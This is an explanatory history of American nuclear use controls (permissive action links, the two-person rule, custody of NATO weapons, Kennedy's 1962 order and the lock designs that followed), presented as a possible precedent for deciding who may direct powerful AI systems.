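# Permissive action links and nuclear two-person rules as precedents for AI safeguards

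## What nuclear use controls are meant to do

Nuclear use controls are the devices and procedures that allow the authorized use of a nuclear weapon and prevent its unauthorized use. The two best known are the American permissive action link (PAL) and two-person rule. A PAL is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. The two-person rule requires two qualified people to be present and act together for any sensitive task. President Kennedy ordered the installation of PALs in June 1962, according to computer-security researcher Steven Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004). Together, the two measures provide some sixty years of experience in restricting who can direct a very powerful technology, which makes them a possible precedent for safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI).

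### The always/never problem

*Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, states that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it and must never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason. It adds that insiders call this the "always/never rule".

In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), Peter Feaver, who studies relations between civilian leaders and the military at Duke University, explained to a Senate committee why the United States must ensure both that its nuclear weapons will work when needed and that they won't detonate by accident or without authorization. He said deterrence depends on an adversary's belief that American weapons will work even after a devastating attack. An enemy who thought a clever first strike could disable them would have a strong reason to strike early in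 a crisis. But a single accidental or unauthorized detonation could also set off an escalation that threatens civilization, so the assurance against that has to be very high as well.

A measure that serves one demand can make the other harder to meet. Feaver's example is predelegation, advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances without a fresh presidential order. It makes the arsenal harder to paralyse with a surprise attack, but it also lets more people make the decision, including some confused by battle. President Eisenhower gave such permission in the late 1950s, with restrictions. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a large Russian attack and could not reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle,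 2025), a history of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, traces how later presidents narrowed these permissions. The last formal one Knight-Boyle identifies, held by the commander of North American air defence, seems to have ended in 1992.

A lock can also keep a weapon from working when its use is authorized, because the lock jams or the code does not arrive. Bellovin (2004) notes in *The secret code is 00000000* that the Pentagon worried a good deal about both. Safer explosives have drawbacks too. The Department of Defense prefers a type that resists shock and heat better than the conventional kind, but it is heavier and bulkier, and some weapons have no room for it.

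Time pressure makes all this worse. Experts cited by Knight-Boyle estimate that a president warned of incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to decide before the ability to respond was at risk. Every additional check uses up some of that time.

Feaver does not think the problem has a permanent solution. The right balance shifts with technology and the state of the world, so he wants officials to manage it continuously. He also describes a "paradox of control": the more tightly senior levels restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find workarounds, which the senior levels may not know about. A rule that appears to strengthen "never" can therefore weaken it.

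### Safety, custody, use control and authentication

People often use the word "control" for four different jobs.

Safety, in the narrow sense, means that a weapon does not explode by accident. The Department of Defense limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it. That chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any credible accident, such as an aircraft crash or a fire. Designers enclose the critical parts in a barrier against stray electricity. Switches called strong links let energy through only after receiving a distinctive pattern of pulses, which lightning or static is extremely unlikely to imitate. Components called weak links fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the barrier gives way.

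Bellovin points out that the pattern of pulses is unclassified. Unlike a lock meant to stop people, a safeguard against accidental causes such as lightning doesn't need a secret.

Custody is physical possession of a weapon, as distinct from the authority to order its use. The distinction mattered in NATO, where allied forces stood ready to deliver some American weapons. An American custodial unit held these weapons, but the authority to order their use lay with the president. According to *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Department of Defense safety manual, the unit could hand them over only after an order had come down two chains, from NATO commanders to the allied unit and from American commanders to the custodial unit.

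Use control deals with deliberate acts. The Department of Energy's *Use Control* defines it as systems, devices or procedures that allow timely authorized use while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized detonation. Accepting delay is a weaker standard than the one-in-a-billion limit for accidents, because a person, unlike lightning, can study a lock and try again. The Department of Defense chapter that contains the accident limits gives no probability for deliberate misuse. Instead, the department's security standard requires American forces to regain control immediately if someone does get hold of a weapon, and a lock that holds long enough gives them time to do so.

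A crew must authenticate a launch order, which means confirming that it came from the president's command system. The authentication codes are separate from the codes that unlock missiles and warheads, although the same message contains both.

Official usage does not follow these four headings neatly. The Pentagon's definition of safety covers unauthorized actions as well as accidents, and its 1996 manual calls use control and safety "inseparable". The meaning of "positive" also varies. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific* uses "positive controls" for those that keep weapons available and "negative controls" for those that prevent use by mistake, whereas the "positive measures" in the 1996 manual are preventive.

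### From the president's order to the weapon

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and he needs nobody's consent to do so. This power is called sole authority. A military aide follows him everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", which holds a menu of strike options and secure communications equipment. The president proves who he is with a code on a plastic card, the "biscuit". This is the origin of the popular idea that the president carries "the nuclear codes", which Knight-Boyle calls a misconception. The president has no code of his own that fires a weapon.

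The president's call goes to a command centre, most likely the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Officers there check his identity and turn his decision into an emergency action message, a coded order that nuclear crews can authenticate. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2024) lists sending this message as one of the command system's four functions. The others are detecting an attack, bringing the president and his advisers into conference, and keeping control of the forces that survive. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes, and codes that unlock missiles and warheads. The centre could send it within about a minute of the president's order.

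In *Loose Cannons*, Bruce Blair (2020) recalls being on alert with his crewmate in an underground launch centre in Montana at the height of the Cold War. Around midnight, an emergency message from the Pentagon ordered them to prepare to fire their missiles.

Such a crew has two officers. They open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, the order is genuine as far as the crew can tell. At the appointed time both officers turn their launch keys together, which is the most familiar use of the two-person rule. Five crews are responsible for each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and a launch needs only two crews to turn their keys, so one crew's refusal does not stop an order. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people. The two-person rule also applies outside launches, whenever someone has authorized access to a weapon,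 and each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

Launching a missile requires a code as well as keys. The code unlocks a launch-enable system, which is a lock on the missile or its launch equipment, outside the warhead. According to the Department of Defense, crews of land-based missiles and missile submarines need a code from outside before they can launch, and bomber crews need one before they can use their bombs or cruise missiles. The code reaches them only after the president has authorized use, so two officers who agreed to launch on their own would not have it.

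The PAL is inside the weapon. Bellovin complains that even well-informed writers confuse it with a launch-enable system. If someone removed a warhead from its missile, the PAL would go with the warhead and the launch-enable system would stay with the missile. The Pentagon's definition of a PAL covers both, because it includes any coded device that blocks arming or launching and is "included in or attached to" a weapon system. Not every American weapon has every kind of lock.

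Nobody can recall a ballistic missile or disarm it after launch. Sensors in the weapon prevent it from arming unless it has gone through the accelerations and other physical conditions of a real flight, but they don't check whether the order to launch was a good one.

All of these devices depend on rules and on the people who carry them out. Feaver calls devices such as the PAL the system's hardware, the rules its software, and the people its "wetware". The rules cover, for example, who holds the PAL codes and who may pass them on. He told the senators that past reviews had found faults in the rules and the people more often than in the hardware.

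### Which control stops whom

Bellovin lists the people whom PALs keep from using a weapon: enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or are under pressure, and allies. A full list of dangers must also include accidents, forged orders and a leader who recklessly gives a real order.

| Danger | Main controls | Where they sit |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Electrical barrier, strong and weak links, flight sensors | Inside the weapon |
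| Thief, terrorist or enemy who captures a weapon | Guards; PAL; devices that disable the weapon | Storage site; the weapon |
| Ally with access to an American weapon | American custody; PAL | Custodial unit; inside the weapon |
| Rogue officer | Two-person rule; launch-enable system; PAL on weapons that have one | Crew; missile or aircraft; inside the weapon |
| Forged order | President's identification card; authentication codes; sealed cards | Command centre; crew |
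| Reckless leader | None of the above | |

A control against one of these dangers may be worthless against another. Under a two-person rule, two honest officers will still carry out a forged order if they cannot tell that it is forged. Even perfect authentication does not stop an officer who intends to act without an order, and custody does not protect weapons from their own custodians.

The PAL appears in several rows, and there is some dispute about which of them it was for. Bellovin argues that it was meant to deal with physical capture and with allies, and that it "had nothing to do with our own launch officers". Yet elsewhere he quotes a declassified passage, from the papers behind Kennedy's order, that recommends the equipment as protection against "individual psychotics" and against unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons in a crisis. The two statements are compatible because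 by "launch officers" Bellovin means the crews of long-range missiles. He accepts that PALs removed the danger posed by a desperate junior officer near the front in West Germany, with a short-range weapon and Soviet armour approaching.

The last row of the table is empty because the chain carries out the president's decision. The card identifies him, the message conveys his decision, and the codes that open the locks go out because he has given the order. Once he has decided, his military advisers "are then required to transmit and implement the orders", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing paper for members of Congress. Better locks would make his control more exact but would not restrain him. A poll that Knight-Boyle cites found 61 percent of Americans somewhat or very uncomfortable with this arrangement.

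Discussion of AI and nuclear weapons in Washington has mostly been about using AI within the command system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that some members of Congress worry an autonomous system might authorize a launch. It also cites a policy statement in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. Nuclear controls become a precedent for AI safeguards in a different case, when the AI system is itself the powerful thing that people want to direct. As with a nuclear weapon, a thief or an employee acting alone could take control of such a system, or it could follow an instruction that only appears to come from someone in charge. This raises the questions of who may direct the system, what stops a person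 who has no right to, and what stops a person who has the right and abuses it.

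## Why the locks were introduced: American weapons in allied hands, 1959 to 1964

Kennedy's order of June 1962 concerned American nuclear weapons in Europe, many of them on aircraft and missiles belonging to allied forces. By then American custody of those weapons had become so weak that members of Congress doubted whether the arrangement was legal.

Custody had caused argument inside the United States since 1946, when the law gave physical possession of nuclear weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The armed services wanted possession themselves, arguing that they needed instant access in an emergency and that men who would use a weapon in battle had to have handled and repaired it first. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the department gained full custody of the weapons at military storage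 sites only in 1959. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy*, sent to Kennedy's national security adviser, shows that the AEC soon controlled less than a tenth of the stockpile. Military officers now had to keep the weapons in American hands, including at bases run by other countries.

### American warheads on allied aircraft and missiles

Congress amended the atomic energy law in 1958 so that the United States could share more nuclear information with its NATO allies. The allies would provide aircraft and missiles, and the United States would provide warheads and keep possession of them. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy* explained that the executive branch accepted Congress's view that a president could not transfer nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime without a treaty or an agreement approved by both houses.

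The Jupiter, a medium-range ballistic missile, is an example of this division. Most allies refused it, and only Italy and Turkey accepted. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein describes an October 1959 agreement under which Turkey would own fifteen of the missiles and the United States would own the warheads. He calls the arrangement cumbersome.

Aircraft raised a harder problem. Allied squadrons normally kept four aircraft each on quick-reaction alert, loaded with American bombs and ready to take off at very short notice. The 1965 newspaper report *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads* describes them waiting near the end of the runway, under American terms that forbade them to fly patrols with the weapons. An ally who wanted to use a warhead kept in an American storehouse first had to get it out, but when the bomb was already on an allied aircraft with an allied pilot in the cockpit, the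 custodian had to stop the aircraft from leaving.

Placing American weapons with allied forces raised the always/never problem again. To survive a surprise attack and be of any use, the weapons had to be close to the forces that would deliver them. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its history that the quick reaction this allowed was not "by any means compatible" with the requirements for safety and protection against inadvertent launch.

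The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that oversaw the nuclear programme, had begun to object before it saw the bases. In January 1960 the State Department defended a plan to put American warheads on British interceptors in peacetime. The committee discussed custody of the weapons at a closed session on 2 February. Ramey, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, recalls that a New York paper ran an evidently well-informed story the next morning, and that the president had to discuss the subject publicly the same day. The committee's opposition stalled the British plan. In about 1962 it also blocked a Pentagon proposal to let British and Belgian pilots fly with American nuclear air-to-air missiles.

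Diplomats had trouble finding out what was happening at the sites. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a reprint of a National Security Archive commentary, describes an inspection that John Millar proposed but did not get to make. His colleague Phillip Farley then suggested raising the matter with General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, during a visit to Washington.

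### What the Joint Committee found

In November and December 1960 five members of the committee, led by Representative Chet Holifield, visited more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The AEC's acting chairman went with them. The committee had also asked two weapons scientists, Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory and John Foster of Livermore, to look into possible electronic locks.

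Holifield later described the tour to General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a secret session recorded in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962). He said the United States had custody in a technical sense, but "for all practical purposes" had turned it over to friendly nations and kept "just a token custody". He thought this was especially dangerous where a government was unstable or infiltrated by communists, because of the risk of espionage and sabotage.

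In one story from the tour, a fully armed alert aircraft sat on a German or Turkish runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only American control in sight was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. Asked what he would do if the pilot decided to take off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb. The exact details are hazy, but the story fits what Holifield told Lemnitzer.

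Communications were poor as well. At one base the visitors found that the link to Norstad's headquarters in Paris depended on commercial and local telephone lines. An order to use the weapons or to hold fire might therefore not arrive.

Holifield sent the group's report to Kennedy on 15 February 1961, less than a month after the inauguration. In the covering letter, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) drew the president's attention to unauthorized use and accidental detonation under a "fictional" system of custody. The group wanted Washington to re-examine NATO's whole military role without abandoning the alliance. It opposed building the Jupiter sites in Turkey and suggested submarine-launched Polaris missiles as a replacement. Its options for custody ranged from the United States taking back complete possession of the weapons to openly transferring them to individual allies.

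Holifield objected on legal grounds that the Atomic Energy Act used the words "transfer" and "possession" but never "custody". He thought the Pentagon had devised a notion of custody that let it claim formal possession of weapons it no longer possessed in practice. He was willing to change the law, but he did not want most members of Congress to go on believing that the old rules applied.

To restore meaningful American possession of the weapons, Agnew proposed during the trip that an electronic device be put in the weapon, with the master control in American hands. Holifield recalled that the idea was to guard against seizure of the weapons or "a 'Colonel's Revolt'". An ally might still take a weapon from its American guard but would lack what was needed to arm it.

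The AEC's laboratories began work soon after the group came home. Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, worked on the locks with Los Alamos and showed Congress a prototype electromechanical lock in the spring of 1961. The name was still unsettled in September 1962, when Holifield called the device a "Prescribed Action Link". Bellovin (2004) gives its original name as "Prohibited Action Link". The military reportedly preferred "permissive".

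### Kennedy stops the dispersals

Kennedy was still reading Holifield's report when he met the Joint Chiefs on 23 February 1961. The Department of the Navy's *Debrief of President's Meeting with JCS on 23 Feb 1961* (1961) records that he wanted all of them to read it. He asked whether the control of nuclear weapons "actually conformed to law" and whether he should change the procedures. If a large conventional attack was driving the Europeans back, he asked, would they not fire their nuclear weapons, and how could Washington control it?

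According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and Bundy then halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans to install PALs were under way.

In April 1961 French generals in Algiers rebelled against President de Gaulle while France had a nuclear device at its test site in the Algerian Sahara. Bellovin writes that France carried out one test to destroy a bomb before the rebel generals could seize it. The rebellion showed Americans that the army of a major ally could turn on its own government with a nuclear weapon nearby. It came too late to have inspired Agnew's proposal, and American locks would not have protected a French device.

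Holifield repeatedly raised the subject of France. In September 1962 he told Lemnitzer that he had just read about bullets hitting de Gaulle's car, one of them inches from his head. Holifield feared chaos if de Gaulle died, and thought any nuclear arrangement with France had to take account of who might succeed him.

The Berlin crisis made the question more pressing. On 31 August 1961 Kennedy asked Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, to have a task force under General Earle Partridge urgently review control of nuclear weapons in Europe. In October, Secretary of State Dean Rusk passed on its preliminary findings in the memorandum *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*. Partridge considered weapons meant for American forces adequately protected against accidents and seizure, but recommended stronger American custody of those meant for allied forces. He also asked the Pentagon and the AEC to give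 priority to the "permissive link", which Rusk described as a combination lock whose combination the custodians would receive only when someone authorized firing.

Two other ideas in the memorandum needed no new equipment. Norstad had told Kennedy that he wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from front-line units, which might feel compelled to use them before the enemy could destroy or capture them. He had also spoken of giving the weapons to special units attached to a high level of command. The task force's members knew of no action on either idea. They also had the opposite worry, that an attack might destroy the vulnerable command posts and the weapons before anyone could authorize their use.

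In the spring of 1962 the Pentagon proposed dispersing about 1,000 more warheads for allied forces, which would bring the total to roughly 1,580 by July. Security for the weapons already in place was still uneven. At air force sites where American weapons were attached to allied aircraft or missiles, American custodians did not control who entered the fenced areas, and they relied on local allied personnel to deal with intruders. Allied personnel also helped enforce the two-person rule on the Americans.

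### Wiesner's memorandum

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, reported on 29 May 1962 on what it would take to put locks on the weapons in Europe. His memorandum is attached to Kennedy's order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), or NSAM 160. Before discussing equipment he asked what the locks were supposed to achieve, and listed four possible aims in rising order of technical difficulty:

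1. Protect weapons against "an individual psychotic".
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use "by our own or allied military forces" at times of high tension or in combat.
4. Make sure that nobody could use a weapon after an organized group or a foreign power had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing measures gave at least some protection against a disturbed individual, but he admitted that no available equipment could fully protect a seized weapon. That would require further development, so that a weapon would destroy itself if someone tried to get around the lock. A seized weapon is harder to protect because a government that has captured one can put its own experts to work on it, whereas a lone soldier has little time before others intervene.

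He took the best equipment available and worked out what it could do and how soon it could be in place, without choosing among the four aims. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take this lock, so they would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a separate part the weapon needed to work. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would stay in self-destructing safes.

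Wiesner had no locking equipment to offer for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon. Because troops might take it close to the front, it was the weapon most likely to be in the hands of frightened soldiers. According to the OpEdNews reprint, American officials worried about "unauthorized firing" of the weapon in a crisis. It stayed in West Germany until 1967.

A lock's effect would also depend on who knew the number. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold it, even the American custodial officer beside the weapon. Giving it to the custodian would leave readiness unchanged and still deny the number to an ally, but it would not stop the custodian himself. If a distant headquarters held the number, the lock would restrain him too, but the weapon would be useless if the number did not get through. Wiesner regarded this as a problem of communication and management. He assured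 Kennedy that in an emergency the government could release the numbers to the custodians and return to the existing arrangement.

Even so, he expected the equipment to deter forces holding the weapons in a crisis, and he called its added protection against disturbed individuals "probably decisive". His review did not cover the legal and political requirements of control.

The AEC supplied dates and costs for five programmes, all on a crash basis. Its estimates in the White House memorandum were as follows:

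| Alternative | Weapons covered | Installation complete | Total cost ($ million) | Cost in fiscal year 1963 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiters in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| III | All weapons for allied forces, British systems included | December 1963 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
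| IV | As III, plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| V | As IV, plus American weapons based in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

Locks for every weapon assigned to allied forces would cost $10.2 million. Extending them to American forces' weapons would add $13.2 million and eight months, so more than half the money in the largest programme would go towards locking weapons that no ally was supposed to operate. Wiesner considered even the full sum relatively small, which left Kennedy to decide on policy grounds.

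Beyond the crash programme, he recommended building an improved electronic lock into the electrical system of every future weapon, so that the option of locking it would always exist. He also wanted research on mechanisms that would destroy a weapon if someone tried to bypass its lock.

### What Kennedy ordered

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the largest programme. In NSAM 160, he committed the government to buying suitable devices for all nuclear weapons already dispersed to NATO commands or sent there later, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". He told McNamara to submit an installation schedule and to consult Rusk about the political problems of assigning some weapons to American forces and others to allies. He also told the AEC to study more advanced devices urgently.

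The order went further than the Joint Committee wanted. The members had asked for locks, but they objected to putting them on American ships and on other weapons wholly in American hands, where Holifield thought the locks might cause needless obstruction or delay. The members also wanted some experience operating the locks before the government installed them on everything. The Joint Chiefs had similar objections. The government nevertheless asked Congress for $23.3 million, almost exactly the AEC's estimate for the full programme.

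The Jupiters in Turkey did not yet have locks when the Cuban missile crisis began that October. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles if necessary to prevent a launch without the president's explicit permission. Agnew had given the sentry much the same advice.

### Whom the locks were meant to stop

In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) traces Kennedy's order to concern about the countries hosting the weapons and about Warsaw Pact forces overrunning bases before anyone could use or evacuate the weapons. He argues that senior generals were wrong to take the order as a sign that Kennedy distrusted the American military.

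The committee's records support Bellovin's account of where the idea came from. Agnew proposed his device after seeing allied bases, and Holifield told Lemnitzer that he wanted protection against saboteurs and spies, not a "fail safe type of thing". Bellovin also argues that Kennedy could never have justified the locks to Congress as a defence against American officers. Holifield's complaint about locking weapons in American custody suggests that Bellovin is right about this.

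But Congress's reasons were not necessarily the administration's. Wiesner named "our own" forces alongside allied ones, and Kennedy ordered locks for both. Seven months earlier, the *NATO Nuclear Safeguards* memorandum had also linked the locks to American forces. It reported that commanders of American field units had orders not to fire nuclear weapons, or even make final preparations, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe. It then said that the permissive link would make controls against "such unauthorized use" by these units more effective.

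A wish to treat NATO members uniformly may well have influenced the decision to include American forces. Holifield complained that the president's advisers cared too much about such uniformity. When they decided against giving two-stage weapons (hydrogen bombs) to allied alert squadrons, they had removed them from American alert squadrons too. Perhaps they wanted locks on American weapons mainly so that the allies would not feel singled out. The instruction to consult Rusk about political problems fits that reading, but Wiesner's concern with forces under stress and the passage about American field units remain unexplained by it.

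Securing captured weapons also seems unlikely to have been the main purpose of the locks that Kennedy bought. Wiesner had told him plainly that they could not fully protect a seized weapon. In 1962 they offered much better protection against an individual or military unit that already had the weapon and might use it without orders. The fear of capture nevertheless helped to start the programme and shaped the research that followed.

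Bellovin's account is therefore too narrow if it leaves out American troops in Europe. Missile crews in the United States are a separate case, because NSAM 160 did not apply to their weapons. Bellovin says the coded switches later fitted to those missiles were meant to guard against misbehaviour by launch officers, and that the senior commanders had access to the codes.

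## How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link is a switch inside a nuclear weapon that stays open until someone enters the right code. While the switch is open, it breaks an electrical path that the weapon needs in order to arm.

In January 1961, soon after the tour of allied bases, Agnew proposed placing a small coded receiver deep inside the weapon and running a cable from it to a socket that a crew could reach. The receiver would interrupt critical arming circuits and complete them only when it got the right signal. A crew could then unlock the weapon without opening it, but nobody could easily get at the receiver.

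Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, traces the switch to work on preventing accidents. Stevens, who spent most of his career on weapon safety, did not work on the first locks and relied on documents and conversations with people who did. In 1960, he writes, the Sandia engineers Leon Smith and Don Cotter gave Agnew a routine briefing on new safety components. Missile warheads could carry sensors that detected the conditions of a real flight, but a demolition charge does not fly, so it has no distinctive conditions to detect. Their colleague Don Wilkes had invented an electromechanical switch that responded instead to a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Stevens calls the pulses "a code, but not in a cryptographic sense". After visiting the allied bases, Agnew saw that the same switch could keep a weapon unusable until Americans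 supplied the code.

### Why a safety switch is not a lock

Modern American weapons still have strong links that work on Wilkes's principle. Engineers call the pattern that closes a strong link the unique signal. Bellovin describes it as a string of 24 bits, and a single wrong bit makes the switch lock up. Twenty-four bits allow about 16.8 million patterns, compared with one million codes for a six-digit lock. But the pattern is unclassified, so its length doesn't stop someone who has looked it up.

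The lock and the safety switch also have to close at different times. Stevens explains that both are normally open switches in the arming circuits. The safety switch should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target. The lock should close as soon as possible after a proper order arrives, so that the crew can get ready. If one switch served both purposes, it would have to close too early for safety or too late for readiness. Sandia therefore kept the hardware separate and had different groups of engineers develop each set.

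The Pentagon's view that use control and safety are inseparable is consistent with this policy. It means that designers who add a lock must check that it has not made the weapon less safe, which they can do while keeping the switches apart.

Stevens gives an example of how the two could conflict in service. The B61-5 bomb had both a PAL and the newer safety switches, but the ageing F-4 aircraft that carried it on alert for NATO could not send the unique signal in flight. Someone on the ground had to send the signal or bypass the safety switch. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it when they entered the PAL code, which he understood they would do as late as practicable. The Air Force chose the bypass, so the bombs stood on alert with one of their two safeguards against accidental detonation bypassed.

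### Inside the barrier

The Department of Defense manual names two launch-enable systems, the Positive Enable System for land-based missiles and the Code Enable System for bombs and cruise missiles. They differ from PALs mainly in how they are protected against tampering. Bellovin points out that a PAL is inside the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier and a launch-enable system is outside it. The barrier matters because a person who cannot open a lock may try to bypass it. A launch-enable system depends on guards, fences and a shortage of time to keep people from working on it. The weapon itself provides some of that protection for a PAL, even after someone has stolen the weapon.

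A launch-enable system can still be adequate against a crew, because the crew is under observation and has little time. The B-1 bomber used both kinds of lock in succession. The crew could not operate the PALs from the cockpit, so the PALs on alert bombs were unlocked before takeoff. In the air, the crew still needed an authorization code to use the bombs.

The manual lists two other protections inside the warhead. Command disablement lets authorized people disable critical components, for instance when they are about to lose a weapon. An active protection system may detect tampering and disable components automatically. Wiesner had recommended research on such mechanisms. The Livermore laboratory did the early work, which the AEC moved to Sandia in 1963. According to Stevens, the development projects were complete by late 1965, and the technology was available but had no customer yet.

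### From combination locks to Category F

The earliest locks were mechanical combination locks. Some filled a space where a crew had to insert a component, some interrupted a circuit, and others covered the arming controls. Later versions had combinations long enough to split between two people, so that each could know only half.

Engineers sorted the electrical locks that followed into lettered categories. Published accounts disagree on some details, and they list no Category E.

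| Type | Digits in code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3, later more | Blocks a component, a circuit or access to the controls |
| Category A | 4 (5 in some accounts) | Electromechanical switch for missiles; a crew enters the code with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 | For bombs; allows control from some cockpits; personnel can check the code, relock the weapon or change the code; later models limit wrong tries |
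| Category C | 6 | Limits wrong tries; possibly only a late form of Category B |
| Category D | 6 | Accepts several codes, including codes for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 | At least partly electronic; limits wrong tries and disables the weapon |

Category A was Wilkes's switch. A crew had to operate it on the ground, before committing the weapon to a target. Cotter and Smith took the prototype to briefings in Washington as hand luggage on commercial flights. The equipment weighed about 25 pounds with its control boxes and batteries. In service, the batteries and their chargers became unreliable, which was a serious problem because the weapon could not work unless the switch did.

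Category B was somewhat more convenient because it used fewer wires, so an aircraft could carry the controls in its cockpit. It also had a function for checking the code set in the weapon. With any remote lock, that code may differ from the one on file at headquarters, and without a way to check, nobody would find out until an authorized launch failed.

A weapon with a Category D link could respond differently to different codes. One code might unlock a whole group of weapons, and another might give the crew a realistic response in an exercise without unlocking anything. This gave commanders more choice about what to release, but the equipment also had to distinguish correctly between more instructions.

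New designs replaced old ones slowly. Bellovin notes that in 1981, almost twenty years after Kennedy's order, half the locks in use were still mechanical. He describes the newest type as based on a microprocessor, possibly with some mechanical parts.

Early locks relied on being hard to reach, and some carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. That protection weakens if the manual leaks. Later designs disable the weapon when someone tampers with it, so they depend less on the intruder's ignorance.

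### Testing the locks

Sandia's engineers had no performance specification for the new locks. Stevens recalls that nobody had defined the threats or the proper responses to them. The laboratory therefore appointed people to attack its own designs, a practice it called "blackhatting".

An early test showed that the choice of attacker mattered a great deal. Sandia sent a prototype of Wilkes's switch to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-making and code-breaking service, whose specialists tried for about two weeks to discover its code and failed. John Kane, from Wilkes's division at Sandia, was not satisfied and eventually found a way to do it. Stevens thinks the episode weakens the usual argument that testers must be independent of the designers, since Kane was not very independent but knew small electromechanical switches extremely well.

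For later tests, Sandia nevertheless hired two outside organizations, the Stanford Research Institute and a small local company, to attack the two leading technologies, electromechanical and electronic, between July 1963 and November 1965.

All of these tests covered only the protective hardware, a limit that Stevens includes in his definition of the method. They left out code management and other administrative procedures, where, according to Feaver, later reviews more often found faults. A lock could pass every test at Sandia and still be opened by an unauthorized person if someone had given them the code.

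### What limiting the tries achieves

Stevens says no single probability can meaningfully describe use control, because the risk depends on who is attacking and how. Guessing is an exception, since anyone can calculate the chance of guessing a random code.

Suppose a lock allows five tries. This is an assumed figure. A six-digit lock has a million possible codes, from 000000 to 999999. A thief who tries five different ones has covered five of the million, so the chance of success is 5 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 200,000. The same answer comes from multiplying the chances of failing each time:

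999,999/1,000,000 × 999,998/999,999 × 999,997/999,998 × 999,996/999,997 × 999,995/999,996 = 999,995/1,000,000

Five guesses at a four-digit code have a 1 in 2,000 chance of including the right one. With a twelve-digit code, which has a trillion possible values, the chance falls to 1 in 200 billion.

Without a limit on attempts, a longer code would only delay a thief. At an assumed ten seconds per attempt, trying every six-digit code would take about 116 days, and trying every twelve-digit code would take more than 300,000 years. With a limit, even a six-digit code is very hard to guess, however long the thief has.

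The limit could also shut out an authorized crew, which is the always/never problem on a small scale. If a trained crew mistyped the code once in a hundred attempts, and each attempt was independent, the chance of five mistakes in a row would be one in ten billion. But if headquarters had sent the wrong code, all five tries would fail. If the lock was the kind that disables the weapon permanently, the crew could not use the weapon, which would have to go back to the factory.

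Giving several weapons the same code barely changes the chance that a thief guesses a code, but it makes a correct guess more damaging. A thief with ten weapons that use six-digit codes would have fifty tries in all, and a chance of about 50 in a million of opening at least one, whether or not the weapons share a code. If they do share one, a single correct guess opens all ten. A leaked code would also open all ten, and a leak is probably the more realistic danger.

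All these figures assume that the codes are random and secret, so they do not apply to a predictable code, such as the string of zeros reportedly set for Minuteman missiles.

### Who holds the codes

Once the hardware existed, Cotter and Smith went to Europe to help American officers devise a system for managing the codes and releasing them when the president authorized use. The officers had to decide how far down the chain of command to send the codes. The codes are more likely to leak if many people hold them, but if only a few headquarters do, an enemy may destroy the codes along with the headquarters.

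Bellovin found that American PAL codes are moderately widely distributed and that air bases store them in encrypted form. The officer in charge of an individual weapon does not normally have its code. Bellovin suggests, without claiming that the system works this way, that the message authorizing use could contain the key to decrypt the stored codes. A base could then keep the codes close to its weapons but be unable to read them until the order came.

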